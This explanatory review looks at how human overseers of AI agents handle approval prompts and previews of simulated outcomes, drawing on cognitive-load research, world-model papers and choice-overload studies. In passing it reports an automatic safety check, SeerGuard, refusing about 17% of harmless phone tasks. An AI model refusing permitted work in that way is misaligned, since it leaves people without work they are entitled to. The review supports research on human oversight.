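# Comparing Several Simulated Outcomes When Supervising AI Agents: Cognitive Load and Interface Design

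## What a person must do to compare several possible outcomes

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. It may search the web, edit files, run commands or pay for things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a language model set within a control loop, an interface, a representation of the current state and a set of permissions. The overseer is the person who approves, corrects or stops the agent's actions. Often the overseer also set the task, though in a company one person may delegate the work and another may oversee it.

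Overseers exercise much of this control through approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse the agent's next action. These prompts usually name that action and little else. A preview goes further by showing one or more simulated outcomes. A simulated outcome is a prediction, made before the agent acts, of what would happen if the overseer chose a particular option. A 2026 proposal is to show the overseer several options and their simulated outcomes at once.

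Seeing some of the consequences before choosing should help overseers choose better, but each added outcome also gives them more to read, and they already have plenty. No known experiment tests the full arrangement, so the evidence has to come from related cases, including shoppers, emergency planners, operators of unmanned vehicles and people who check the work of computer-using agents. People in all these cases have to compare things, which is more work than it appears to be.

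### Sixty values and six pairs

Suppose a sales manager has told an agent to get her to a Thursday morning meeting in another city, and the rail unions have threatened a strike. A plain approval prompt would show her something like "Buy flight, €190, non-refundable" with a choice of yes or no.

With a preview, she instead compares four options: keeping the train ticket she already holds, buying the flight, hiring a car, or travelling on Wednesday evening and booking a hotel. She cares about five criteria: cost, arrival time, hours spent travelling, how much money she gets back if plans change, and how much she sleeps. There are three possible conditions on the day: a full strike, a reduced timetable, or normal service. If the agent predicts every criterion for every option under every condition, she has 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 values to read.

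Comparing the outcomes takes more work than reading them. Four options make six pairs, and the two options in each pair can differ in 15 places (five criteria under three conditions), so a complete side-by-side comparison involves up to 90 differences. The number of values grows in proportion to the number of options, but the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* options, grows roughly with the square.

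| Options | Values to read | Pairs of options | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 4 | 60 | 6 | 90 |
| 6 | 90 | 15 | 225 |

Nobody has to work through all 90. If she could boil each option down to a single score, three comparisons would do: keep the best option so far and check each new one against it. The textbook score for option *i* is

$$S_i = \sum_k p_k \sum_j w_j \, x_{ijk}$$

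where *x* is how good the option is on criterion *j* under condition *k*, *w* is how much she cares about that criterion, and *p* is the probability of that condition. The arithmetic is trivial for a computer. The weights are the trouble, because no prediction about trains contains them. Only the sales manager can decide whether two hours of sleep are worth €60, and she has probably never put a number on it. If the agent guesses her weights and displays a ranking, she has less to read, but she is then judging the agent's guess about her along with its guess about the trip.

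### What fits in the mind at once

Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at a given moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its size at about seven items. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of experiments and argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and that the real limit averages about four chunks. A chunk is anything the mind handles as one unit, so a frequent flyer may remember "the 7 a.m. flight" as a single chunk that includes the price, the queue and the 4 a.m. alarm. Cowan specified that the limit appears only when people cannot rehearse the items or group them into bigger chunks. His later summary, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives a limit of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

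The limit of four applies to what a person must hold in her head, not to how many options or numbers a preview can show. The screen stores the numbers, and she can look back at them. She has to remember her unfinished comparison, for instance that the car is the best option so far, that it does worse on sleep, and that she has not yet looked at the reduced timetable. This suggests that layout matters a good deal. If each option is on its own page, she must also remember numbers that are no longer on the screen, and the limit of four becomes a problem.

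People are also limited in how many things they can relate to one another, and a screen helps less with this limit. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested it using bar graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the level of others. The 30 participants, who were academics according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), had to complete descriptions to match the graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three interacting variables to four. At five, the participants did no better than chance.

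The trip quickly gets close to this limit. The best option depends on the strike, and its advantage depends on the criterion, which makes three variables. Doubt about whether the agent forecasts trains and roads equally well adds a fourth. But Halford's team chose problems that can't be split into smaller ones, and travel choices usually can be. The sales manager can compare the options on cost first and then on sleep. The limit therefore applies to the most tangled comparisons, not to every preview.

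Psychologists call the demand that a task places on this limited attention and memory its cognitive load. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Nearly a tenth of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). After finishing a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. As *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* explains, researchers can either average the six ratings, which gives the "raw" score, or first have each person weight them by how much each contributed to the workload.

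Researchers often record time and errors as well, but all three measures have weaknesses that matter for previews. The NASA-TLX measures how hard the work felt, so a low score can mean that the display made comparison easy or that the person gave up comparing. A short reading time has the same two possible explanations. Errors are the most informative of the three, but counting them requires a task with a known right answer, which real trips seldom have.

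### Shortcuts

People do give up comparing, in fairly orderly ways. The psychologist John Payne reported in 1976 that people turn to simplifying rules more often as the number of alternatives rises. One such rule is elimination by aspects, in which a person sets a cut-off on one criterion, rejects every option that fails it, and moves to the next criterion. The sales manager might refuse to spend more than €150. She reads the 12 cost figures, drops the flight and the hotel, and has 24 values left for the train and the car, so she reads 36 values instead of 60. She also loses the Wednesday journey, which may be the only option that gets her there rested whatever the unions do. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, a study of bank loan officers, uses the standard term for this sort of rule, "noncompensatory", meaning that a high value on one dimension cannot make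 up for a low value on another.

Another rule is to take the first acceptable option, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. If the train is first in the list and looks good enough, she stops after reading 15 values. Her choice then depends largely on the order of the list, which the agent set.

*Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (Johnson and Payne, 1985) examined the hypothesis that people choose a strategy partly for its accuracy and partly for how much mental effort it takes. *Deciding how to decide* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 2012), a chapter of a 1993 book that went online in 2012, adds that elimination by aspects brings the processing within human limits. On this view, these rules are a reasonable response to a display with too much to process, rather than laziness. For designers, this means that a fifth option may change how people read the other four, and may even reduce how much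 of the display they use. Most of the early research concerned consumers deciding what to buy, so whether it applies to other kinds of decision needs checking.

Experienced people often skip the comparison. Gary A. Klein, who interviewed fireground commanders in the 1980s, found that they rarely weighed options side by side. They recognised the kind of fire they faced, thought of one workable action, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. If they foresaw one, they adjusted the action or tried another. A preview of a single action might support this habit better than a table of four, which might only interrupt it. But the commanders had experience of fires, whereas the overseer of an agent may be looking at a command she would never have typed herself, with no similar cases to recognise it from.

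### Seeing, understanding, foreseeing

Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness describes more exactly what the overseer has to know. At its three levels, a person perceives the relevant facts, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Here, the overseer reads the word "non-refundable" in the prompt (perception), realises that €190 is lost if the strike doesn't happen (comprehension), and foresees a Thursday morning when the trains are running normally and she has two paid tickets (projection).

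The main appeal of a preview is that it supplies a ready-made projection. This is also its main danger, because someone who receives a forecast without working through the underlying facts is in a poor position to notice when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting an automated system's output when it is wrong. An overseer who accepts a correct forecast without reading it may be careless, but she has not over-relied on it in this sense. An experiment can therefore detect overreliance only if some of the outputs are wrong and the experimenters know which.

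In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect overreliance with two biases. In automation bias, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In anchoring, they agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Both biases apply fairly directly to previews, and anchoring applies more directly if the display marks one option as recommended.

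### The overseer's workload today

The sales manager had one decision to make, but according to Mitchell and colleagues, a person overseeing a working agent must judge each step as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects, follow a plan through many steps, and remember what the agent has already done. They also argue that long use of AI systems weakens these abilities. Their position paper draws on older research into automation and reports no new experiment.

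Two other 2026 papers on overload also make claims without testing them. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise other people's work and warn that too many plausible options from AI systems can end in "decision paralysis", which is also the worry about previews. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a system for submarines that would hold back low-value alerts when the technician on watch is busy. They say their central claim, that data about the vessel's surroundings can predict when people will review badly, is a hypothesis.

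Researchers have measured something narrower, and much of the evidence is self-reported. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected. This is a failure of projection in Endsley's sense, and a good preview might prevent such failures.

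Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers rarely watched an agent live, and many trusted its plan to describe accurately what it went on to do. They also put effort into planning beforehand, and one described telling the agent which approach was correct when several were possible. So people already do some choosing among options before the agent starts, without simulated outcomes to help them. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent Claude Code, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), are consistent with this: users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are probably harmless.

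Incident reports also provide some evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had allowed actions to go through without a prompt. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Of these reports, the 31 give the strongest support for previews. However, a preview doesn't help a person who has switched the prompts off, and longer prompts might well lead more people to do so.

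### When a preview informs

All of this needs a common yardstick. A preview informs if the expected value of the choice a person makes with it, minus the cost of reading it, exceeds the expected value of the choice the same person would make without it:

$$E[V(\text{choice with preview})] - c > E[V(\text{choice without preview})]$$

In a simplified version of the trip, the sales manager has two options. The train is worth €200 to her, after the fare, if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. The flight is worth €120 either way. There is a 30% chance that a strike stops the train. Without a preview, the train has an expected value of 0.7 × 200 = €140, so she keeps her ticket. If a preview always predicted correctly whether the train would run, she could take the train when it runs and fly when it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 120 = €176. The preview is worth showing to her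 if she values the time and attention needed to read it at less than the €36 difference.

The preview needn't be perfect. If it predicts correctly four times in five, whether or not the strike goes ahead, and she follows it, she gets about €158, still a gain of €18. A preview that correctly gives the exact fare, seat and scheduled arrival time for both options but leaves out the strike gains her nothing. She keeps the train, as she would have done anyway, and has spent time reading. An accurate preview can therefore be useless, because a preview is worth reading only if it changes a choice for the better.

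A preview can also do harm. In standard decision theory, free information never lowers the expected value for an ideal reasoner, who can always ignore it, but people can't always do that and may rely on it too much. If the strike forecast were no better than a coin toss and the sales manager followed it anyway, she would end up with €130, €10 less than with no preview. An accurate preview can do similar harm if it is so long that she falls back on a single cut-off and rules out the option she would otherwise have chosen.

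The overseer bears the cost *c* with every prompt but benefits only when a preview changes their choice. If an agent shows a hundred previews that each take €1 worth of attention, and only one changes a choice, saving €36, the overseer has a net loss of €64. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Previews are therefore most likely to be worthwhile when a wrong choice would cause a large loss and the overseer is undecided.

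To run this test properly, researchers have to compare how well people decide with and without the preview, using decisions whose results can be scored. It is much easier to ask whether people liked the display, but they may prefer one that leads to worse decisions. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may prefer not to have designs that reduce overreliance.

Confidence is a slightly better guide to whether people are lost. In Halford's experiment it fell along with performance as the problems got harder, so people sometimes notice when they can't follow. They may not notice when supervising agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents said they fully understood agent behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves to a researcher, described partial understanding or none. The two groups were different people, but the researchers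 caution that people usually overestimate their own understanding.

Decision time is the most ambiguous measure. A good preview can shorten a decision by making the answer plain, or lengthen it by revealing a problem that needs careful thought. Mitchell and colleagues would treat falling review times as a warning sign, because overseers who take less and less time while approving just as often may have stopped reading.

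## A 2026 proposal to show overseers the agent's alternatives

At each step of a task, an agent could take several actions, such as searching for flights or reading the news about the strike. Each action leads to further choices, so the possibilities form a tree. Some agents search this tree explicitly. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, simulates many sequences of actions and spends more effort on the branches that have gone well so far. The overseer usually sees only the path the agent prefers and has to approve or reject it.

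He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, argue that this gives the overseer control without foresight. She can stop or change any single action, but she has to imagine its consequences herself, and people do this badly when early choices affect much later ones. In March 2026 they proposed simulation-in-the-loop, in which the agent would display several paths before committing to any of them and mark each with its likely risks, opportunities, trade-offs and uncertainties. They distinguish this from planning, in which the agent looks for the best path. The display is meant to help the overseer understand which paths exist, and perhaps discover that she wants something she hadn't asked for.

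### The flight with a one-hour layover

The proposal uses the example of a trip through several cities. The agent proposes booking a flight with a one-hour layover, Path A. With an ordinary approval prompt, the traveller sees that this flight is available and cheaper than the others, and she may well approve it. In the preview, Path A carries a warning of a 30% delay risk because the connection is short. Path B is a later flight that costs $50 more but has a longer layover and no delay risk. Path D goes to a different airport, which the traveller hadn't considered.

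He and Lim put no price on a delay, so their example doesn't settle whether Path B is worth the extra $50. The sums that follow are an added illustration and not theirs. Suppose a missed connection costs the traveller $400 for a new ticket and a hotel, the 30% is her chance of missing it, and Path B removes that risk entirely. Her average gain in dollars from switching to Path B is then

$$0.30 \times 400 - 50 = 70$$

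If the true chance of missing the connection is only 10%, switching loses her $10 on average, because she pays $50 to avoid an expected loss of $40. The two flights have the same expected cost when a missed connection would cost her $50 divided by the chance of missing it, which is about $167 at 30% and $500 at 10%.

With $400 at stake, Path B is better whenever the chance of a missed connection is above 12.5%, so she would still pick the right flight if the true chance were half the forecast. But she needs to know what the 30% refers to. A "delay risk" could mean the chance that the first flight is late, and many passengers on late flights still make their connections. If only one delay in three caused a missed connection, her chance of missing it would be 10%, and the label, though accurate, would lead her to pay for the worse option.

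If the agent knew about the $400, it could do this sum itself and book the best path without a display. Path D is a better argument for a display, because the other airport may be an hour further from the traveller's hotel or ten minutes from her sister's house, and the agent probably doesn't know which. He and Lim count this kind of discovery as a separate benefit.

### How far, how many, how much detail

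A designer of such a preview has three things to decide, according to He and Lim, and each of them has a cost.

The first is how far ahead to simulate. A preview that stops at the booking confirmation would not show a missed connection later in the trip. A preview of the whole trip takes longer to read, and its errors build up. If each step of a forecast has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a five-step forecast has only about a 59% chance of being entirely right.

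The number of paths shown also matters. A single path is the easiest to read but gives the overseer nothing to compare it with, while many paths may overwhelm her. Three choices at each of four steps already make 81 paths, so the tree has to be pruned. He and Lim want the system to leave out trivial and near-identical paths and keep those that reveal a real trade-off, a hidden risk or an unexpected opportunity. This is sensible, but it lets the system decide what counts as a real trade-off, and the overseer can't object to paths she isn't shown.

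Some agents may not have many alternatives to display. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, studied agents that operate a phone through its graphical user interface (GUI), the screens and buttons a person would use. They measured the entropy of an agent's choices, which is zero if it always picks the same action and rises as its choices become more varied. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, the average was 0.15 on one set of phone tasks and 0.08 on another, compared with 0.34 on a benchmark of calls to software tools. Such an agent mostly repeats its first choice when sampled again. Larger models such as Gemini 3 Flash proposed more varied actions, so they may have several alternatives to show, but a designer should check this before promising the overseer four options.

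The last decision is how detailed the simulation should be. A detailed simulation, such as executing the code in a safe copy, is informative but slow. A rough sketch by a language model is quick, but it may leave out something critical or make something up. He and Lim would base the choice on how much is at stake.

The three demands multiply, as options, criteria and conditions did for the sales manager's trip. If people can't integrate the simulated outcomes into their decisions, He and Lim warn, "simulation adds noise rather than insight." When that happens is an empirical question, and their perspective paper reports no user study.

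### The nearest test so far

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to testing the full proposal. The researchers gave 48 people who knew some statistics two research questions each: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and what decides fights between capuchin monkeys. For either question, analysts can defend several choices of variables and statistical model, and the results range from negative to positive depending on those choices.

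Participants first stated what they believed. They then saw results that the researchers described as AI-generated, and stated their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or the highest result. For the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with a grid showing which choices had led to which result. The main measure was the weight of advice:

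$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final belief} - \text{initial belief}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{initial belief}}$$

Participants gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight when they could see alternatives, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means adopting it completely. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the possible results. They spent 138 seconds longer reading. On scales from 1 to 9, they rated the difficulty of the material 0.67 points higher and the difficulty caused by its presentation 0.41 points higher. They rated the effort that went into learning 0.18 points higher, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

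Going from three analyses to nine changed less. It lowered the weight of advice by an estimated 0.08 more and added an estimated 26 seconds, but the groups were so small that either effect could be zero or go the other way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a small sample of paths may be a good compromise. Their data are compatible with that but don't establish it.

The finding that most directly supports He and Lim is that only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative variable or model when asked in a follow-up question what they would try next. People seldom think of the paths an agent didn't take, even when they have the training to do so. But once participants saw the alternatives, they used them in very different ways. Several became less certain and several settled on the middle result, both of which seem reasonable. Others looked for the one "correct" analysis,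 and one chose the analysis that best fitted what they already believed.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. The researchers always chose an extreme analysis as the single one to show, so they had set it up to mislead. An agent's first choice might instead fall near the middle, and then the alternatives would have little to correct. All the results were also defensible, so participants who accepted one were not accepting a wrong answer, although the researchers call this overreliance. The biggest difference from previews is that the analyses had already run, so participants had no action to approve and no reason to wonder whether a forecast would come true.

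Other projects from 2026 have built parts of the arrangement. *Atlas* (2026) describes a tree in which researchers can look up, after a run, the paths an agent pursued, put off or ruled out. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) lets policymakers compare branching futures before deciding, but it simulates how crowds of people might react to a policy, not what an agent is about to do. The experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concerns approving an agent's actions, but with one stated consequence instead of several futures.

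### Where the simulated outcomes come from

When the agent can't try an action in a safe copy of its environment, the result has to be predicted. A world model predicts the next state of an environment after an action. For an agent that works through a graphical interface, that state is normally the next screen.

Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, built a world model for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Given a screenshot and a proposed action, it works in two stages. First, a model that handles both images and text writes a short description of what will change, such as a dialog box opening. Then an image editor redraws the screenshot with only that change. The split suits office software, where most clicks alter only a small part of the screen. The team trained both stages on recordings of agents using the real programs, and had GPT-5 describe what had changed from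 one screenshot to the next.

In one of their examples, an agent has to add a password to an Excel workbook. It proposes several clicks, including "Title" and "Protect Workbook". The world model draws the screen that would follow each click, and the agent compares the pictures and picks "Protect Workbook". He and Lim want nearly the same display, but for a human overseer instead of a program.

The predictions were useful but far from dependable. GPT-5, acting as judge, gave the trained model's written descriptions an average score of 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for the same model before training. In a harder test, an agent chose its next action twice, once from the real screen and once from the predicted description. The two choices matched 56% of the time when the agent was GPT-4.1-mini and 47% when it was Gemini 2.0 Flash. This suggests that a description could seem accurate but omit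 information the agent needed to choose its next action.

The benefit to the agents was correspondingly small. Predicted pictures raised GPT-4o's task score from 0.456 to 0.472. When the agents got the description as well as the picture, all four did worse than with the picture alone, and two did worse than with no preview. Guan and colleagues suspect the text and the picture sometimes contradicted each other, or that their separate errors added up. This looks a lot like the noise that He and Lim feared, although programs don't read as people do.

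Xu and colleagues got larger gains on phones and found that more detailed predictions didn't help more. They compared several formats, including a short text about what would change, a text describing the whole next screen, and code rendered as a picture of that screen. The agent proposed three actions, the world model predicted the result of each, and Gemini 3 Flash picked one. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the short text raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3 Flash completed from 50.6% to 66.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 56.0% to 63.8%. Part of these gains may come from having three attempts and a judge. With rendered pictures, Gemini 3 Flash reached only 53.4% and used almost four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as with the short text.

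Previews could also make a better agent perform worse. Xu and colleagues put Qwen3-VL-8B into a second agent framework that had more reasoning and self-checking, where it completed 57.2% of tasks unaided. It completed 55.2% with the short text and 51.1% with rendered pictures. Sometimes the agent had already proposed the right action, but the world model predicted the wrong outcome for it. An overseer who already knows what to do runs the same risk, and if a preview is judged by whether it leads to better choices, she would be better off without it.

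All of these predictions cover a single step. A preview of a whole path has to chain them together, and the models did worst at this. In *GUI-CC*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had world models predict 500 recorded sequences of phone use screen by screen, basing each prediction on the previous predicted screen. They then measured what share of the recorded actions a person could have carried out, in order, before a predicted screen lacked something the next action needed. GPT Image 2 did best, with an average of 16.7%, or about two steps of a twelve-step task. The same model scored 99.9 out of 100 for how readable and usable its screens looked.

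Scores were higher in a second version of the test, where an agent could react to the predicted screens instead of following a fixed script. The best world model, GPT-5.5, supported 70.9% of the milestones toward finishing a task, but it was also the agent and the judge, which may have inflated its score. Fu and colleagues reviewed 200 failures by hand and attributed 42% to missing knowledge of how an app or the phone behaves. In another 33%, a small early mistake grew as later predictions built on it, and in 25% the model lost track of something, such as text the user had typed or an item they had saved.

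This combination is a problem for an overseer because a wrong screen looks as good as a right one. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error that is just as hard to spot. The predicted screens often stayed close to the current one even when the real next screen was very different, and this got worse as the real change got bigger. A preview with this fault would be most likely to understate an action's effect when that effect is large. To avoid this, the paper's model scores each action directly from its internal numerical representation, without drawing a screen. This cut prediction time by up to 98.9% and raised the agents' success rates, but it leaves nothing for a person to look at.

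That is understandable, since people were rarely the intended readers. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a world model as something an agent consults before it commits to calling a tool. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), the Hunyuan AI Data Team used an image generator as a world model to produce 79,266 training examples for agents. Neither use requires a display that a busy person could understand.

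World models also serve as automatic safety checks. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, trained one to describe in words what an action on a phone will do and to label the action safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the system refuses the action and ends the task. They tested it on 150 risky and 100 harmless tasks. Their combined scores imply that the share of risky tasks completed by the agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from about 43% to 13%, while the share of harmless tasks refused rose from almost none to about 17%. An overseer who saw the predicted consequence might have allowed some of those harmless tasks, but the system doesn't offer her any options.

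SeerGuard's world model also answered yes-or-no questions about the next screen. It got 76.2% right, while people got 83.2% and guessing would get about 50%. The preview may therefore be less accurate than what an attentive overseer who knows the app would expect to happen. It could still help overseers who are tired, hurried or looking at unfamiliar software, as they often are. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these tests with stronger ones, so the gap may have closed.

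Even a perfect model of this kind could not have supplied the 30% in the flight example, because it predicts only what the software will do, such as show a payment page after a click on "Book". Whether the plane is late depends on weather, crews and airports, so that figure would have to come from flight records or a language model's guess. He and Lim warn that such guesses can be too optimistic or miss something the outcome depends on. The 30% would also be harder to check than the payment page prediction, because checking it would take many flights rather than one click.

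## Experiments on having too many options

Even if every simulated outcome were accurate, the overseer would still have to choose among them, and He and Lim warn that too many could overwhelm her. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied the same concern about shoppers for more than two decades. They call it choice overload, the idea that extra options lead people to choose worse, like their choice less, or choose nothing. The idea quickly became famous, but the evidence for it is mixed, and little of that evidence concerns whether people choose correctly.

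### The jam table

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table near the entrance of an upscale grocery store in California. Sometimes it held 24 jams and sometimes six. They gave everyone who came to the table a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand, which let them count the buyers. Their paper, *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), gives the results:

| | 24 jams | 6 jams |
|---|---|---|
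| Shoppers who passed the table | 242 | 260 |
| Shoppers who stopped | 145 (60%) | 104 (40%) |
| Those who stopped and later bought jam | 4 (3%) | 31 (30%) |

The large display attracted more people but sold much less. Of everyone who walked past, including those who didn't stop, about 12% bought jam when the table held six varieties and under 2% when it held 24.

Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from either six or 30 chocolates. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that those with 30 enjoyed the choice more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, while people who chose from six gave theirs 6.3. In another experiment, students could write an essay on a topic from a list of either six or 30. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a review by Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues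 (2024), reports that 74% of the students with six topics handed in an essay, compared with 60% of those with 30. The students with six topics also wrote better essays. Iyengar and Lepper measured satisfaction with the chocolates but counted only visits and purchases at the jam tables, so the review is mistaken in saying that people who bought from the six-jam table were happier with their jam.

Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice the original sample, and found no sign of overload. Attempts to repeat the chocolate result, with chocolates and with jelly beans, also failed. The new experiments differed from the old ones in small ways, such as the country and details of the procedure. But if differences that small can make the effect disappear, it is a poor basis for a rule about screens.

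### An average of almost zero

Scheibehenne and colleagues then gathered every experiment they could find, published or not. Their data covered 63 conditions from 50 experiments, in which 5,036 participants chose among things like wine, mobile phones, charities and dating partners. Each experiment compared a small set of options with a large one. The small sets averaged about seven options and the large ones about 34.

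To combine measures as different as jam sales and satisfaction ratings, the meta-analysis converted each result into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means overload, and a negative one means people did better with more options. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The jam study had an effect of 0.77, but the average over all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with even a small average effect in either direction.

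An average near zero doesn't mean that the number of options never matters. It could come from 63 results that are all near zero, or from large harms in some settings and large benefits in others. The individual results ran from −1.89 to 1.21. Some of that spread is chance, because many of the experiments were small, but Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effects also differed, with a variance of 0.12. They didn't turn this into a range, but if the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within

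$$0.02 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{0.12} \approx -0.66 \text{ to } 0.70$$

On that assumption, extra options would cause overload of at least 0.2 in about 30% of settings and a benefit of at least 0.2 in about 26%, so a designer could not reliably predict the effect on a particular screen from the average alone.

But the effects may not follow a bell curve. When the researchers dropped the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero, but the share of variation that chance couldn't account for fell from 68% to 22%. This suggests that extra options usually do little and that a few unusual settings produce big effects. If so, designers mostly don't need to worry about the number of options, unless the preview resembles one of those settings.

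The published record may also exaggerate overload. Experiments in journals scored 0.27 higher than unpublished ones after adjustment for other differences, and newer experiments found less overload than older ones. Surprising results are often published first, with later attempts to repeat them finding smaller effects.

### When more options do harm

Some researchers ran the same comparison under two conditions. Scheibehenne and colleagues list the results separately, and they differ a lot:

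| Choice | Options | Effect in one condition | Effect in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 4 or 16 | −0.36 with an ideal already in mind | 0.72 without one |
| Pencils | 6 or 30 | −0.12 with one attribute described | 0.81 with six |
| MP3 players | 6 or 30 | −0.28 with four attributes | 0.54 with nine |
| Chocolates | 6 or 30 | 0.08 with no time pressure | 1.21 under time pressure |

Many of these groups were small (21 people in each condition of the time-pressure experiment), so the exact values are not very reliable. The rows for pencils and MP3 players are still the most interesting for preview design. Thirty pencils with one attribute each give a person 30 values to read, while thirty options with six attributes each give 180. Only the longer descriptions came with overload, though the number of options was the same. A preview that predicts five criteria under three conditions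 for each option has a similar problem, even with few options.

The table also shows how an average can mislead. The first two chocolate results average 0.18, which describes neither the people who had an ideal in mind nor the people who didn't. In 2010, Alexander Chernev, who ran that experiment, and his co-authors Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected that such groups are too different to pool. In *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010)*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) recalculated their average without the conditions that involved prior preferences, expertise or time pressure, and got 0.04. When they also removed their own experiments, the average rose to 0.14, and the confidence interval still included zero. They wrote that their first analysis had left out the disputed conditions, and that they added them at the request of reviewers, one of whom was among the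 three critics.

The reply also rightly points out that although knowing what you want seems to protect you from overload, not knowing doesn't necessarily cause it. In 58 of the 63 conditions, people had no strong preferences or expertise, yet the average effect was near zero.

In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) ran a larger analysis of 99 observations from 7,202 people. They identified four moderators, which are conditions that change the size or direction of an effect. Each moderator reliably influenced overload, and the overall effect of having more options was significant once they accounted for all four.

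The moderator called choice set complexity concerns how the options compare in value. If one flight beats the others on every count because it is cheaper, earlier and refundable, adding another makes little difference. If every flight is best at something, each new one adds another trade-off. Options are also harder to compare when each has a feature the others lack, for example when the train has a quiet carriage and the airport has a lounge.

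Decision task difficulty concerns how people have to choose, regardless of what the options are worth. Time limits, long descriptions and confusing layouts raise it, and having to justify the choice afterwards can too. In an earlier experiment on charities, Scheibehenne and colleagues found overload among people who knew they would have to justify their choice. An employee who approves an agent's actions may well have to do the same.

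Preference uncertainty means that the person choosing doesn't already know what they want, which makes a long list harder to use. Someone who always takes the aisle seat on the first flight out can skim a long list for it. The sales manager from the earlier example has never decided how much two hours of sleep is worth to her, so she would have to work out what she wants while she reads.

The decision goal is a person's reason for looking at the options. Someone who must book a holiday home tonight has to choose one, unlike someone browsing for fun, who can stop at any time. Chernev and colleagues also found more overload when people mainly wanted to save effort. An overseer who opens a preview to learn what is possible is less prone to overload than one who wants to dismiss the prompt and get back to her own work.

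Approval prompts meet several of the conditions that make overload more likely. They interrupt busy people, who may not know the commands involved and often want to be done quickly. Overseers might therefore be overloaded more often than the average shopper in these experiments, though nobody has measured the four moderators on agents' approval screens.

The 2010 and 2015 results can both be right. Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged the effect across the settings researchers had happened to test, whereas Chernev and colleagues modelled how it varies between settings. They disagree about how well anyone can predict overload in a new case. Each of the four moderators is a broad label covering several different manipulations, so a designer can use them to see where overload is likely, but not to determine whether four options are too many.

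### A best number that moves

McShane and Böckenholt (2018), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, developed a method that accounts for many results coming from the same papers and the same participants. According to Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, McShane and Böckenholt's analysis found strong evidence of overload, while a 2014 analysis by Simonsohn and colleagues found a general lack of support for it.

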